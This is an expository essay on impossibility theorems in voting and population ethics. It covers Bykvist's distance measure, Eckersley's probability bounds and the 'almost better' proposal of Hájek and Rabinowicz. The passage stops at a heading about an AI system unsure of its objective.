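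The number of voters needed depends on the voting rule and the noise. Flanigan and colleagues consider noise that makes big changes of opinion much less likely than small ones. Each additional pair of candidates that a voter reverses multiplies the probability of the resulting ranking by a factor φ. Suppose there are six candidates and φ falls from 1/5 to 1/10. Under plurality or the Borda count, doubling the number of voters is enough to keep the chance of a tie about as low as before. Under veto, which elects the candidate with the fewest last places, it takes at least 16 times as many voters, because small changes near the top of a ranking don't affect the result.

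Flanigan and colleagues' framework allows a trivial way around Arrow's theorem. A rule that elects voter 1's favourite on every profile but one isn't technically a dictatorship, and with noise it almost always satisfies IIA and unanimity. They therefore propose a stronger condition than non-dictatorship, requiring that on every profile, each voter could submit some ranking whose first choice would lose. They leave open whether noise can reconcile this condition with IIA and unanimity.

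### The size of failures in Scottish elections

An adversarial profile may not resemble a real election. Sana and colleagues used their scores for IIA and unanimity to measure how badly common voting rules fail in 1,070 Scottish council elections. A higher IIA score means that deleting a candidate changes the order of the others less. The unanimity score is based on the pair of candidates whose order in the outcome has the least support among voters. If M is the share of voters who agree with that order, the score is M/(1 − M) when M is below one half, and 1 otherwise.

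The study compared the Borda count, plurality, single transferable vote, and two rules that give one point to each of a voter's top two or top three candidates. The Borda count most often had the highest score on both measures. Its unanimity scores were similar to those of the top-three rule, while plurality and single transferable vote formed a separate group, with scores similar to each other. Elections with more candidates tended to have higher IIA scores but more conflicts with majority preferences.

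The second data set consisted of artificial elections with 1,000 ballots each. Sana and colleagues gave each candidate a strength and generated rankings that tended to favour stronger candidates. In some settings the candidates were fairly equal, and in others one usually dominated. The Borda count again did best overall.

The comparison leaves out the obvious alternative of ranking candidates by pairwise majority whenever that gives a consistent order. When there are no cycles or ties, deleting a candidate never changes the majority ranking of the others, so this method scores 1 on both measures. It would also have scored 1 on both in the Renfrewshire election, where the Borda count scored 0.93 for IIA. Sana and colleagues describe a method that always gets the highest possible unanimity score by ignoring the narrowest majorities until no cycle remains, but they don't test it.

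The scores have other limits. Scottish voters often rank only as many candidates as there are seats, so many ballots are incomplete. Neither score measures proportional representation, which is the purpose of single transferable vote. The paper's version of Arrow's theorem sets no minimum rate or size of failure, so the evidence about ordinary elections comes entirely from the data.

### What depends on the distribution

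Any IIA rule that is not on Mossel's list produces a cycle on at least one profile. If every profile has a positive probability, the rule's paradox probability is therefore also positive, however unevenly the probability is spread across profiles and however strongly voters influence each other.

Both the minimum paradox probability for rules away from the list and the distance from the list depend on the distribution. For independent voters, Koehler and Mossel note that a quantitative theorem holds for any fixed distribution that gives every ranking a positive probability. Majority cycles can still be rare under such a distribution, because majority rule can be close to a rule on the list. Suppose each voter has a 30% chance of ranking a, b, c and a 14% chance of each other ranking. The expected vote is then 58% for a over b, for b over c and for a over c. With 1,001 voters, majority rule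 almost always outputs a, b, c, so it almost never produces a cycle.

When most voters rank the candidates a, b, c, the theorem still holds, because majority rule is very close to a rule on the list, the one that always outputs a, b, c. But majority rule outputs that ranking because the voters prefer it, and would output a different one if they changed their minds, whereas the constant rule ignores them. Being close to a rule on the list is therefore a serious objection when voters are evenly divided, but not when they mostly agree.

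In Koehler and Mossel's model, the theorem fails once β exceeds 3/4. With enough voters, majority rule then almost never produces a cycle. It isn't close to a constant rule, because all six rankings are equally likely to be the collective one. When β is only slightly above 3/4, it isn't close to a dictatorship either, because a given voter agrees with the majority on a pair only a little more than half the time. At much higher values of β, nearly everyone has the same ranking, so majority rule gives almost the same results as letting any one voter decide.

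## Can one population theory come closer to the axioms than another?

Researchers can't test population theories on random profiles as they do voting rules, so Bykvist looks for another measure of how close each theory comes to the axioms. The motive is practical, since climate policy affects how many people will live and how well, and governments can't wait for philosophers to agree on which condition of the Mere Addition Paradox to drop. Governments could instead assign a probability to each population theory and weight its evaluations accordingly. That would require comparing amounts of value across theories, and philosophers disagree about whether such comparisons make sense. A measure of closeness needs only each theory's ranking of the populations. The problem may be less urgent than Bykvist suggests, however, because *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics*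 (Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears 2020) offers two deflationary responses to the worry that disputes in population ethics leave us ignorant about climate policy.

### Axioms as goods to trade off

The idea of satisfying axioms by degrees comes from the economist and philosopher Geoffrey Brennan. *Majoritarian inconsistency, arrow impossibility and the comparative interpretation* (Brennan and Baurmann 2006) applied it to Arrow's theorem. *Liberty, Preference Satisfaction, and the Case against Categories* (Brennan 2015) returned to it with Amartya Sen's "impossibility of a Paretian liberal" as the main example.

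Sen's example has two people and one copy of a risqué novel. Prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it than let Lewd do so. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would rather read it than see it go unread. If each may decide whether to read it, then nobody reading it ranks above Prude reading it, and Lewd reading it ranks above nobody reading it. But both people prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so unanimity completes a cycle. Brennan treats this as a tension between liberty and preference satisfaction, which a society can each have more or less of. He compares it with Ronald Coase's work on how people with conflicting activities should accommodate each other.

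Brennan's analogy, as Bykvist reports it, is a shopper who wants ten bananas and seven apples a week but can't afford them all. The shopper should normally buy fewer of both rather than give up one fruit entirely. Maguire (2016), in *Weighing and Reasoning*, describes the proposal as reducing impossibility theorems to optimisation problems. The proposal depends on replacing each of Arrow's conditions with a property that comes in degrees, and Maguire thinks Brennan goes some way towards showing that this is possible.

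We apply the method by identifying the value that a condition promotes and measuring how far a rule falls short of the level the condition requires. For the requirement that a rule handle every profile, Brennan suggests measuring the share of possible individual rankings we would have to exclude. Unanimity promotes preference satisfaction, and we measure the shortfall by the distance from the outcomes in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing.

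Bykvist doubts that this works for population ethics. People accept the same condition for different reasons, so there is no single value to measure. For example, egalitarians, totalists and averagists all accept Non-Anti-Egalitarianism, which is partly why it is on the list. Even if there were a single value, it isn't clear why the condition should correspond to a particular level of it, or how we would find that level.

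The more serious problem is that conditions in population ethics are already claims about trade-offs. Anyone who wants to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion believes that no number of marginal lives can make up for losing enough wonderful ones. Under Brennan's method, this person would look for the best balance between the quality and quantity of lives, but the conditions were supposed to determine which balances are acceptable. The method doesn't help this person unless it comes with a reason to think their belief is wrong.

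This objection is weaker against Brennan's own example, because Sen's condition doesn't specify how much preference satisfaction a given amount of liberty is worth. For population ethics, we need a measure that doesn't require us to decide first how to weigh quality against quantity.

### Counting violations and measuring distance

Bykvist begins with four principles that any measure of closeness should meet:

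- *Closeness Dominance.* If one theory is at least as close as another to every condition, and closer to at least one, it is closer overall.
- *Equal Closeness.* If two theories are equally close to every condition, they are equally close overall.
- *Inclusion.* If one theory has all of another's violations of a condition and some more besides, the other theory is closer to that condition.
- *Identity.* If two theories have exactly the same violations of a condition, they are equally close to it.

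We can't use these principles to compare totalism with averagism, because each theory breaks a condition that the other satisfies. We could instead calculate the proportion of cases in which a theory violates each condition and average the proportions, much as Campbell and Kelly measured dictatorial power by the share of alternatives it covers. But this method doesn't account for Bykvist's point that a tie is closer than a reversal to the ranking a condition requires.

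Bykvist therefore uses a distance that John Kemeny proposed in 1959. A ranking can be written as a list of ordered pairs that includes (x, y) whenever x ranks at least as high as y. The distance between two rankings is the number of pairs on one list but not the other. Of the pairs (x, y) and (y, x), the list contains only the first if x is above y, only the second if y is above x, and both if they tie. A tie is therefore 1 away from either strict order, and the two strict orders are 2 apart.

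Measuring a theory's distance to a condition is harder, because many complete rankings can satisfy the same condition. Totalism and geometrism both satisfy Mere Addition, for example, yet their rankings are 4 apart. Bykvist therefore looks only at the pairs that a condition covers. For Mere Addition, only where a theory puts A+ relative to A matters. The distances for all such pairs add up to the theory's distance from the condition, and its distances from all the conditions add up to its total. Adding up a theory's distances to every ranking that satisfies Mere Addition would give no theory a score of zero, even if it satisfied the condition perfectly, while using the most typical of these rankings as the target would give zero only to theories identical to it.

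In the earlier example with a thousand comparisons, this measure gives a distance of 1,000 to the theory that ties every pair and 2 to the theory that ranks 999 pairs correctly and reverses the last. A theory with more violations can still be closer to the axioms if its violations are mild enough, since three ties add up to 3 and two reversals to 4. Bykvist suggests that anyone who dislikes this can give small departures more weight. If we take square roots before adding, for example, three ties still add up to 3 but two reversals add up to only about 2.8.

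### The thirteen rankings

There are 13 ways to rank A, A+ and Z if we allow ties. Bykvist scores them against strict versions of the three conditions, which require A+ to be better than A, Z to be better than A+, and A to be better than Z.

| Ranking, best first | Distance from Mere Addition | Distance from Non-Anti-Egalitarianism | Distance from avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
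| A+, A, Z (geometrism) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Z, A+, A (totalism) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| A, Z, A+ (averagism) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| A = A+, Z | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Z, A = A+ | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Z = A+, A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| A, Z = A+ | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| A = Z, A+ | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| A+, A = Z | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| A = A+ = Z | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| A+, Z, A | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Z, A, A+ | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| A, A+, Z | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

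The rankings with one tie all score 3 because the conditions form a cycle. If a ranking ties two populations, the conditions require the third to be above one of them and below the other. The ranking can only put the third above both or below both, so it meets one of these requirements and reverses the other.

Bykvist concludes that the measure rules out every theory that ranks any two of the three populations as equally good. These theories include person-affecting views on which adding people makes an outcome neither better nor worse, so that A+ and A are equally good, and views on which A and Z are equally good.

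The three theories left are the ones we started with, and each population comes first in one, second in another and last in the third. Applying Kemeny's distance to these three rankings returns the same three, and a majority vote among them produces Condorcet's cycle. The majority puts A+ above A, Z above A+ and A above Z, which are the three original conditions.

Most of this result doesn't depend on Kemeny's numbers. Geometrism and the ranking that ties A with A+ above Z both reverse Non-Anti-Egalitarianism and avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Geometrism also satisfies Mere Addition, so by Closeness Dominance it is closer overall. The same kind of argument rules out every ranking with exactly one tie and every ranking with two reversals. This leaves totalism, averagism, geometrism and the complete tie, and we need numbers to compare the complete tie with the other three.

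### Changing the scoring

Bykvist leaves other distance measures for later work, but some variations are easy to calculate. The table lists every ranking that comes first under at least one of four scoring methods.

| Ranking, best first | Bykvist's scoring | Squared distances | Weak Mere Addition | Weak Mere Addition and weak avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A+, A, Z (geometrism) | **2** | 4 | 2 | 2 |
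| Z, A+, A (totalism) | **2** | 4 | 2 | **1** |
| A, Z, A+ (averagism) | **2** | 4 | **1** | **1** |
| A = A+ = Z | 3 | **3** | 2 | **1** |
| Z, A = A+ | 3 | 5 | 2 | **1** |
| A = Z, A+ | 3 | 5 | 2 | **1** |

Squaring each distance makes a reversal count four times as much as a tie, and the complete tie then comes closest to the axioms. It comes closest whenever a tie counts less than a third as much as a reversal. Taking square roots instead puts the complete tie last of all 13. Nobody can use a theory on which A, A+ and Z are equally good to choose between them, so its first place under squaring looks more like a reason not to square the distances than a reason to adopt the theory.

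The wording of the conditions makes a bigger difference. In its usual form, Mere Addition requires only that A+ be at least as good as A. When a condition allows more than one ranking of a pair, Bykvist measures the distance to the nearest allowed ranking. A theory that ties A with A+ satisfies this weak form of Mere Addition, and one that ranks A above A+ is only 1 away. Averagism's score falls from 2 to 1, which puts it alone in first place.

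Bykvist also notes that, strictly speaking, a theory avoids the Repugnant Conclusion if it doesn't rank Z above A, so a tie is enough. If we weaken both conditions, totalism's score also falls to 1. Five rankings then share first place, and three of them contain ties.

These changes most weaken the case against person-affecting views. Such views lose points in Bykvist's calculation because the strict condition is incompatible with their central claim, but the paradox doesn't need that condition. With weak Mere Addition, all three rankings that tie A with A+ score 2, the same as totalism and geometrism.

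Averagism's lead isn't very convincing either. A weak condition is easier to accept than a strict one, so violating it should be at least as bad, but the measure penalizes it half as much. Averagism also has a flaw that none of the three conditions covers. If a million people have welfare −100, averagism implies that adding another million at −90 is an improvement, because the average rises to −95.

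Population ethicists often adjust the wording of their conditions. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025), for example, describes the task as balancing axioms by choosing, rejecting and weakening them. Under Bykvist's measure, each such change can alter which theory comes closest, even though the theories stay the same.

### Severity, far-fetched cases and credence

Two violations can be equally far from a condition without being equally bad. Bykvist argues that a theory is worse, other things being equal, if its violations are more severe. Ranking Z above A is especially hard to accept if Z has no more total welfare than A. It is easier to accept if Z has much more total welfare and its members' lives are almost good enough to count as more than barely worth living.

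Judgements of severity can differ, however. Bykvist thinks it is worse to violate Non-Anti-Egalitarianism when equality would reduce well-off people to marginal lives than when some people would gain and nobody would lose. The opposite view seems more natural, because one can defend a theory that does not rank Z above A+ by citing the million people who would lose wonderful lives. That defence is unavailable when the equal population is better for some people and worse for nobody.

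Bykvist would also give less weight to far-fetched violations, such as those involving populations almost too large to be physically possible. Our intuitions about such cases may be unreliable, and a wrong answer matters less if the case will never arise. But a population that is very unlikely to exist can still be a possible outcome of a realistic decision. *Population ethics under risk* (2025) shows that any impossibility theorem about populations extends to risky prospects, given an axiom called State-Wise Dominance, which compares prospects by how good their outcomes are in each possible state of the world.

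These factors can also conflict, since one theory's violations may be more severe but less realistic than another's. Bykvist would include both as weights in the measure of distance from the axioms, and leave decision-makers a good deal of freedom in choosing the weights. Decision-makers who can't settle on one set of weights could use several, and treat one violation as more serious than another only if it comes out as more serious under every set.

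Bykvist's last weight is credence, our degree of confidence in each condition. Suppose our credence is 90% in Non-Anti-Egalitarianism, 80% in avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion and 60% in strict Mere Addition. Multiplying each distance by the credence gives averagism 1.2, totalism 1.6, geometrism 1.8 and the complete tie 2.3. With strict conditions and these three populations, the closest theory is always one that breaks only the condition we trust least. Choosing it amounts to dropping that condition, which the measure was supposed to help us avoid. Credences could be more useful with a larger set of cases, where a theory may break a condition in some and satisfy it in others.

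With weak Mere Addition, the result can be even stranger. If our credence is 90% in that condition and in Non-Anti-Egalitarianism, but only 50% in avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion, averagism scores 0.9 and totalism scores 1.0. The measure therefore favours averagism, even though it breaks a condition we are nearly sure of, while totalism breaks only one we think is as likely to be false as true.

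### Another impossibility theorem?

Bykvist worries that the search for suitable weights could lead to another impossibility theorem at a higher level. Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, discusses a similar threat to how scientists choose theories by several criteria, such as simplicity and fit with the data. If each criterion only ranks the theories, combining the criteria is like combining voters' rankings, and Arrow's theorem may apply. We could likewise treat the rankings of population theories by closeness, severity and far-fetchedness as voters' rankings.

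Okasha's solution is to use more information than rankings provide. The criteria can have different units, as long as each has a scale with no negative values and meaningful ratios. We can then compare a percentage gain on one criterion with a percentage loss on another. Kemeny distances meet these conditions, but severity and far-fetchedness have no agreed scale.

Okasha's critic Michael Morreau argues that there is no threat, because a theory's simplicity could not have been different, so a method for choosing theories doesn't have to handle every possible profile. Totalism's distance from Mere Addition is fixed in the same way. Morreau's argument would remove one reason to think that good weights can't exist, but it doesn't help us find them. Bykvist adds only that researchers on weighted Kemeny distances don't seem to have encountered any very general impossibility theorem.

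As a voting rule, Kemeny's method picks the ranking with the smallest total distance from the voters' rankings. It satisfies transitivity and unanimity and has no dictator, so by Arrow's theorem it must violate IIA, which is one weakness of the approach.

Bykvist's measure has a similar problem. Suppose we keep A and Z but include ten versions of A+, in which the extra 99 million people have welfare 1, 0.9, 0.8 and so on down to 0.1. With the strict conditions, Mere Addition and Non-Anti-Egalitarianism now cover ten pairs each, while avoidance of the Repugnant Conclusion still covers one. Averagism and geometrism each reverse ten pairs and score 20, while totalism reverses one and scores 2. The closest ranking therefore puts Z above A only because we included more versions of A+.

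Bykvist says that the result for three populations extends to theories that break a condition in the same way every time. With simple sums, this is true only if every condition covers the same number of pairs. Averaging the distances for each condition before adding them would restore the three-way tie. But there are infinitely many possible populations, and sums and averages over an infinite set are generally not well defined until we decide how much weight each comparison gets. Bykvist avoids this by assuming a finite set.

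The measure also assumes that a theory can compare every pair of populations. Some theories treat certain populations as incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. Incomparability resembles a tie because it doesn't reverse the required order, but it leaves the two populations unranked. Bykvist doesn't settle how heavily the measure should penalize it.

As of August 2026, the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm listed Bykvist's paper only as a 2024 working paper, and no published reply seems to have appeared. Bykvist isn't sure that the approach can take us far enough, but thinks that even a failed search for the right measure could be useful, because examining the violations closely might persuade us that a condition was too strong, or change our confidence in it.

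Bykvist also counts it as "progress of some sort" that we can already tell decision-makers not to use certain theories. With either the strict or the weaker conditions, the four principles eliminate at least five of the 13 rankings: the three with two reversals, and the two that tie only Z and A+. Totalism, averagism and geometrism don't produce any of these five.

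## Does spreading the violation over many comparisons make it harmless?

Bykvist's measure is for a decision-maker who adopts a single ranking of the outcomes. Any such ranking must break at least one condition outright. Eckersley instead studies objectives that leave some outcomes unranked and objectives that assign probabilities to several complete rankings. Both kinds can replace an outright violation with several weaker ones, but Eckersley proves limits on how weak these can be.

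### Leaving outcomes unranked

In their strict form, the conditions of the Mere Addition Paradox require A+ to be better than A, Z to be better than A+, and A to be better than Z. If an objective ranks A+ above A and A above Z, transitivity requires it to rank A+ above Z. It therefore cannot leave A+ and Z unranked, and it reverses the ranking that the conditions require.

The same thing happens in a cycle of any length, because all but one of the steps together determine how the last pair is ranked. As Eckersley shows, an objective that reverses none of the steps must leave at least two of the pairs unranked. Two can be enough, because removing two steps splits the cycle into two separate chains, and the objective can leave every outcome in one chain unranked against every outcome in the other.

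One of Eckersley's examples is a theory of John Broome's on which it is vague how good a life must be before adding it makes the world better. Suppose this level could be anywhere from 0 to 10. If the level is 0, A+ and Z are both better than A, as totalism implies. If it is 10, every life at welfare 1 or 2 makes a population worse, and A is better than both. The theory therefore doesn't rank A against A+ or Z, so it neither implies nor rejects the Repugnant Conclusion. It still ranks Z above A+.

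An objective that leaves A+ and A unranked still violates Mere Addition, which requires A+ to be at least as good as A. Thornley states Arrhenius's theorem in a form that covers theories with such gaps, and none of these theories satisfies all five conditions.

### Spreading probability around the cycle

An objective can instead assign a probability to each complete ranking. No complete ranking can agree with all n steps of a cycle, so each ranking violates at least one. The average number of violated steps is therefore at least 1. This average equals the sum of the probabilities of violating each step, so at least one of those n probabilities must be 1/n or more. Eckersley reaches the same bound with a longer argument.

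A random choice among n rankings can attain the bound. Each ranking comes from cutting the cycle between two neighbouring outcomes and ordering the outcomes as the remaining steps require, so it breaks only the step at the cut. There are n places to cut, and if each resulting ranking has probability 1/n, the objective breaks each step with probability exactly 1/n.

With three steps, the minimum violation is 1/3. An objective that gives totalism, averagism and geometrism a probability of 1/3 each attains this minimum in the Mere Addition Paradox. Each theory breaks a different one of the three strict conditions, so the objective respects each condition with probability 2/3. With 100 steps, the minimum is 1%, so an objective can respect each step with probability 99%.

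But every ranking in the mixture still breaks at least one step. In a lottery with 100 tickets and one guaranteed winner, each ticket has a 99% chance of losing. Similarly, spreading the probability makes any particular violation unlikely, but the expected number of violations never falls below one.

A learned objective may violate this limit. A model trained on people's choices might assign 99% probability to each step of a three-step cycle. The probabilities that each step fails would then add up to 3%, when they must add up to at least 100%. Eckersley points out that we can't interpret such outputs as probabilities over complete rankings, and that a system using them would have self-contradictory preferences.

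The bound predates its use in ethics. Usiskin (1964), in *Max-Min Probabilities in the Voting Paradox*, found that the smallest of the n probabilities around a cycle can be as high as (n − 1)/n, but no higher. Usiskin also solved the case in which each item has an independent random score. The smallest probability is then at most 61.8% with three items and 73.2% with ten, and it never exceeds 75%. An objective whose uncertainty about each outcome is independent of the rest must therefore break some step with a probability of at least 25%, however long the cycle is. Lowering that probability to 1/n requires carefully coordinated errors.

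### One condition, many steps

A proof with 100 steps doesn't use 100 different conditions. Thomas, in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, represents welfare levels by whole numbers, with 1, 2 and 3 for lives barely worth living and some much higher number for excellent lives. The simplest of the theorems combines Egalitarian Dominance, which favours the better-off of two perfectly equal populations of the same size, with two further conditions:

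- *Quantity.* For any number of people at a positive welfare level above 1, some number of people one level lower is at least as good.
- *Quality.* Some number of excellent lives is at least as good as any number of lives at level 3.

Suppose that excellent lives are at level 100. We start with the population that Quality describes and apply Quantity 98 times, which takes us to an enormous population at level 2. By Egalitarian Dominance, the same number of people at level 3 would be better. But by Quality, our original population is at least as good as the population at level 3, which completes a cycle of 100 steps.

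There are two natural ways to spread the violation:

| Condition | Steps | Chance of breaking it somewhere, if all steps are equally likely to fail | Chance of breaking it somewhere, if all conditions are equally likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 98 | 98% | 33.3% |
| Egalitarian Dominance | 1 | 1% | 33.3% |
| Quality | 1 | 1% | 33.3% |

If every step is equally likely to fail, the objective has a 99% chance of satisfying each application of Quantity, but it almost certainly violates Quantity somewhere. If the three conditions are instead equally likely to fail, the chance of violating Quantity falls to one in three, but the objective also has a one-in-three chance of ranking a population below another in which everyone is worse off.

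Eckersley's counting argument applies to conditions as well as steps. If a theorem has m conditions, every complete ranking breaks at least one of them somewhere in the chain. The probabilities of breaking each condition therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one condition has a probability of 1/m or more of being broken. Arrhenius's favoured theorem has five conditions, so for at least one of them this probability is 20% or more, however many steps the proof takes.

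Which bound matters depends on why we accept Quantity. If we accept it only as a rule of thumb, an exception somewhere in the chain may be tolerable, especially if nobody can tell where it is. Someone who accepts it as a principle believes that enough extra people can make up for any slight loss of welfare, and every ranking that breaks Quantity contains a counterexample to that belief.

### Why the chains can be so long

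Arrhenius's theorems assume Finite Fine-Grainedness, which means that a finite number of slight steps connects any two welfare levels. Thomas suggests thinking of a step as the welfare someone gains by eating one gram of chocolate. With steps that small, a realistic chain from an excellent life to one barely worth living would have far more than 100 steps.

Other conditions make the chains even longer. Suppose that, under Non-Elitism, raising nine of the worst-off people always makes up for one of the best-off dropping a level. When one person drops a level, nine join them there. All ten must then drop to the next level, each with nine more people to compensate, and so on. Moving one person down ten levels this way takes 1,111,111,111 applications of Non-Elitism. An objective could spread its violation over all of them and have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of breaking any given application.

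Thomas also gives a proof with only four steps. *Dominance Addition* requires that a population doesn't get worse when everyone in it becomes better off and we add people with lives worth living. This lets us raise a population of excellent lives by one level and add a huge number of people at level 1. If we added enough people, *Inequality Aversion* then lets us bring everyone to level 2. By Egalitarian Dominance, it is better for everyone to be at level 3 than at level 2, and Quality returns us to the original population. The proof uses each of the four conditions once, so both bounds are 25%.

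Inequality Aversion follows from Non-Elitism, so it summarizes the billion small steps. If an objective spreads its violation thinly over the applications of Non-Elitism, the small probabilities of violating each one add up to the probability that it violates Inequality Aversion in the short proof. Making the proof longer doesn't reduce this total, but it does make each part harder to notice.

One response is to distrust long chains of comparisons. Thomas (2016) argues in *Topics in population ethics* that some of the theorems have little more force than a sorites argument. Such an argument starts from the premise that removing one grain never turns a heap into something else, and concludes that a single grain is a heap. We reject that conclusion even though we can't say which grain made the difference. The comparison fits Quantity well but the four-step proof less well, because anyone who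 finds Inequality Aversion plausible in its own right can't attribute the result to a long chain.

### Breaking the chain

A second response is to deny Finite Fine-Grainedness, as Lexical Totalism does. Thornley cites Thomas's *Some Possibilities in Population Axiology* (2018) as one of the works that identified this weakness in Arrhenius's theorems. To motivate the denial, Thornley uses a thought experiment by Roger Crisp, in which a soul waiting to be born chooses between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who dies at 77, and the life of an oyster, which contains only mild pleasure but lasts as long as the soul likes. Each extra day seems to improve the oyster's life by the same small amount, yet many people would choose Haydn's life no matter how long the oyster's lasted.

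Lexical theories fit this judgement because they put higher goods such as love and autonomy first, but they violate Inequality Aversion. They imply that a population with some lives like Haydn's and any number of 99-year oyster lives would be worse if everyone in it lived as a 100-year oyster instead. Defenders of these theories see this as a reason to reject Inequality Aversion.

They also need to explain why there is a gap between the two kinds of life, given that love and autonomy seem to come in small amounts too. Thornley describes two proposals. Whether a life is meaningful at all might matter more than how meaningful it is. Or an excellent life might need a combination of autonomy, love, knowledge, virtue and meaning, so that a life with only four of the five is much worse. If higher goods do come in small amounts, a different problem arises. *A Dilemma for Lexical and Archimedean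 Views in Population Axiology*, also by Thornley, shows that there is then a good life such that any number of lives like it, however few, is not worse than any number of slightly worse lives, however many.

Thornley's main reply avoids the question of what makes a life good. Even if no small steps lead from Haydn's life to the oyster's, we can always raise the *chance* of ending up with the oyster's life by a small amount. Thornley therefore replaces Non-Elitism and General Non-Extreme Priority with versions about risk. Under the risk version of Non-Elitism, for some small probability p, it is acceptable to raise one person's chance of dropping to the level below by p if enough worse-off people gain.

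The probability p can be as small as 10⁻¹⁰⁰. A coin with that chance of landing heads, flipped a billion times a second since the Big Bang, would have less than a 10⁻⁷³ chance of ever landing heads. It is hard to deny that a large enough benefit to others could justify so small a risk. But the condition applies whatever risk the person already faces, so we can apply it repeatedly, and after 10¹⁰⁰ applications the person is certain to drop a level. Together with transitivity, the risky conditions therefore imply the original ones, even across the gap between Haydn and the oyster, and so lead to the same contradiction.

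Lexical Totalism avoids it only by rejecting the risky version of Non-Elitism. If we rank risky options by the expected amount of each kind of good, even a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of losing some autonomy outweighs any amount of pleasure for any number of oysters. Thornley adds that this matters in practice because every real policy involves some risk. A minister deciding whether to subsidise childcare can't know exactly who will exist as a result.

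*Population ethics under risk* extends the theorems to risky prospects. This leaves little room for the hope, which the paper considers, that probabilities could make population ethics easier, just as some games have an equilibrium only if the players can choose their moves at random. Risk also adds some new problems.

### "Almost better"

In 2016, Parfit tried to build tolerance into comparisons of value. We can't say that either Einstein or Bach was the greater genius, but they don't seem exactly equal, because a slightly greater Bach would still not clearly surpass Einstein. Parfit called such things *imprecisely equally good*. This relation isn't transitive, so in a sequence of ever larger populations with ever lower welfare, each population and the one before it could be imprecisely equally good, and the last could still be worse than the first.

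For Parfit, the imprecision comes from a conflict between the number of people and the quality of the best things in their lives, such as art, science and deep friendship. Arrhenius, in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, accepts that this might block the argument from Quantity if the best things disappear, but they need not. A person might have sixty splendid years followed by twenty years of horrible suffering, making the life as a whole barely worth living. Parfit noticed this possibility and set it aside. If such lives let us derive one version of the Repugnant Conclusion, the others follow, because we can replace these lives with drab ones that all have slightly higher welfare but no art or suffering, and Egalitarian Dominance ranks the resulting population higher.

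Arrhenius also doubts that imprecision can extend to Non-Elitism, where one well-off person loses a little and many badly-off people each gain at least as much. Even if the comparison is imprecise when only one person gains, it should become clear when enough people gain.

Parfit's account also doesn't explain why each step looks like an improvement, when people who compare Bach with Einstein are just unsure. In *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021) call one outcome *better* than another if every preference ordering that a person could reasonably hold ranks it higher, and *almost better* if nearly all of these orderings do. They suggest that each step looks like an improvement because we mistake "almost better" for "better".

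Their smallest example has four populations, numbered from the smallest and best off (1) to the largest and worst off (4), and three permissible orderings, here from best to worst:

- 3, 2, 1, 4
- 2, 1, 4, 3
- 1, 4, 3, 2

Two of the three orderings rank population 2 above population 1, two rank 3 above 2, and two rank 4 above 3. But all three rank 1 above 4. If the same construction is used with 101 populations and 100 orderings, 99% of the orderings rank any given population above the one before it, but all of them rank the first above the last.

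Mathematically, this is Eckersley's mixture, except that the comparison between the first population and the last never fails. The other 100 comparisons each fail with a weight of 1%, so these weights still add up to exactly 1. Hájek and Rabinowicz interpret the weights as shares of reasonable opinion instead of degrees of belief.

This also shows when small tolerances still lead to the conclusion they were meant to avoid. If a fraction t of the orderings reject each step in a sequence of k steps, at most a fraction kt reject at least one step. The rest accept every step and so rank the last population above the first. For example, if 1% reject each of ten steps, the last population is better than the first in at least 90% of the orderings, which makes it almost better. The first population can rank above the last in every ordering only if the tolerances add up to at least 100%. Hájek and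 Rabinowicz note that if "almost better" means that the exceptions have a total weight of zero, which is possible when there are infinitely many orderings, the relation becomes transitive and the paradox returns.

Each permissible ordering must also contain a sharp line of the kind the tolerance was supposed to soften. Hájek and Rabinowicz illustrate this with people who spend their lives listening to Bach, Strauss, the saxophonist Kenny G or the local army band. In every ordering, music turns into muzak at some point, and no number of additional listeners can make up for crossing that line. Only its location varies between orderings. Hájek and Rabinowicz argue that any complete and transitive ordering needs such a threshold to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion in a sequence like this. So although any given application of Quantity holds in 99% of the orderings, none of them satisfies Quantity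 itself.

The approach therefore works best against long arguments. Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024) reply with a short one in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*. In their argument, a million people with excellent lives all become much better off, and a vast number of people whose lives are barely worth living are added. Suppose the resulting population is almost better than the original. By Inequality Aversion, a third population, in which everyone has the same very low level of welfare, can be better than the second in every ordering. The third population is then almost better than the original, although Hájek and Rabinowicz wanted to rank it below the original.

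They could deny that the first change is an improvement, on the grounds that it creates inequality. But Arrhenius and Stefánsson argue that this leads to trouble even when the number of people is fixed. Consider three populations, with some made-up numbers:

- First: 1 million people at welfare 50.
- Second: 1 million people at 60 and another million at 90.
- Third: 2 million people at 55.

The third population is surely at least as good as the first, since it has more people, all of them are better off, and there is no inequality. So if some permissible ordering ranks the second below the first because the second is unequal, then by transitivity it can't rank the second above the third. But everyone in the second is better off than everyone in the third, so Hájek and Rabinowicz would have to give up the principle that this makes the second better.

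They could instead say that the first change is bad because not everyone has a wonderful life any more, whether or not there is inequality. Arrhenius and Stefánsson reply that no traditional view of distribution gives this fact any special importance. The concern seems less arbitrary than they suggest, since people who reject the Repugnant Conclusion already care about wonderful lives. But a permissible ordering would have to give this concern enormous weight.

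Arrhenius and Stefánsson also ask what we should choose when one option is almost better than another. If 99 out of 100 reasonable orderings rank the first option higher, it seems sensible to choose it. We can then restate the original argument as an argument about which population to choose.

### An AI system that is unsure of its objective

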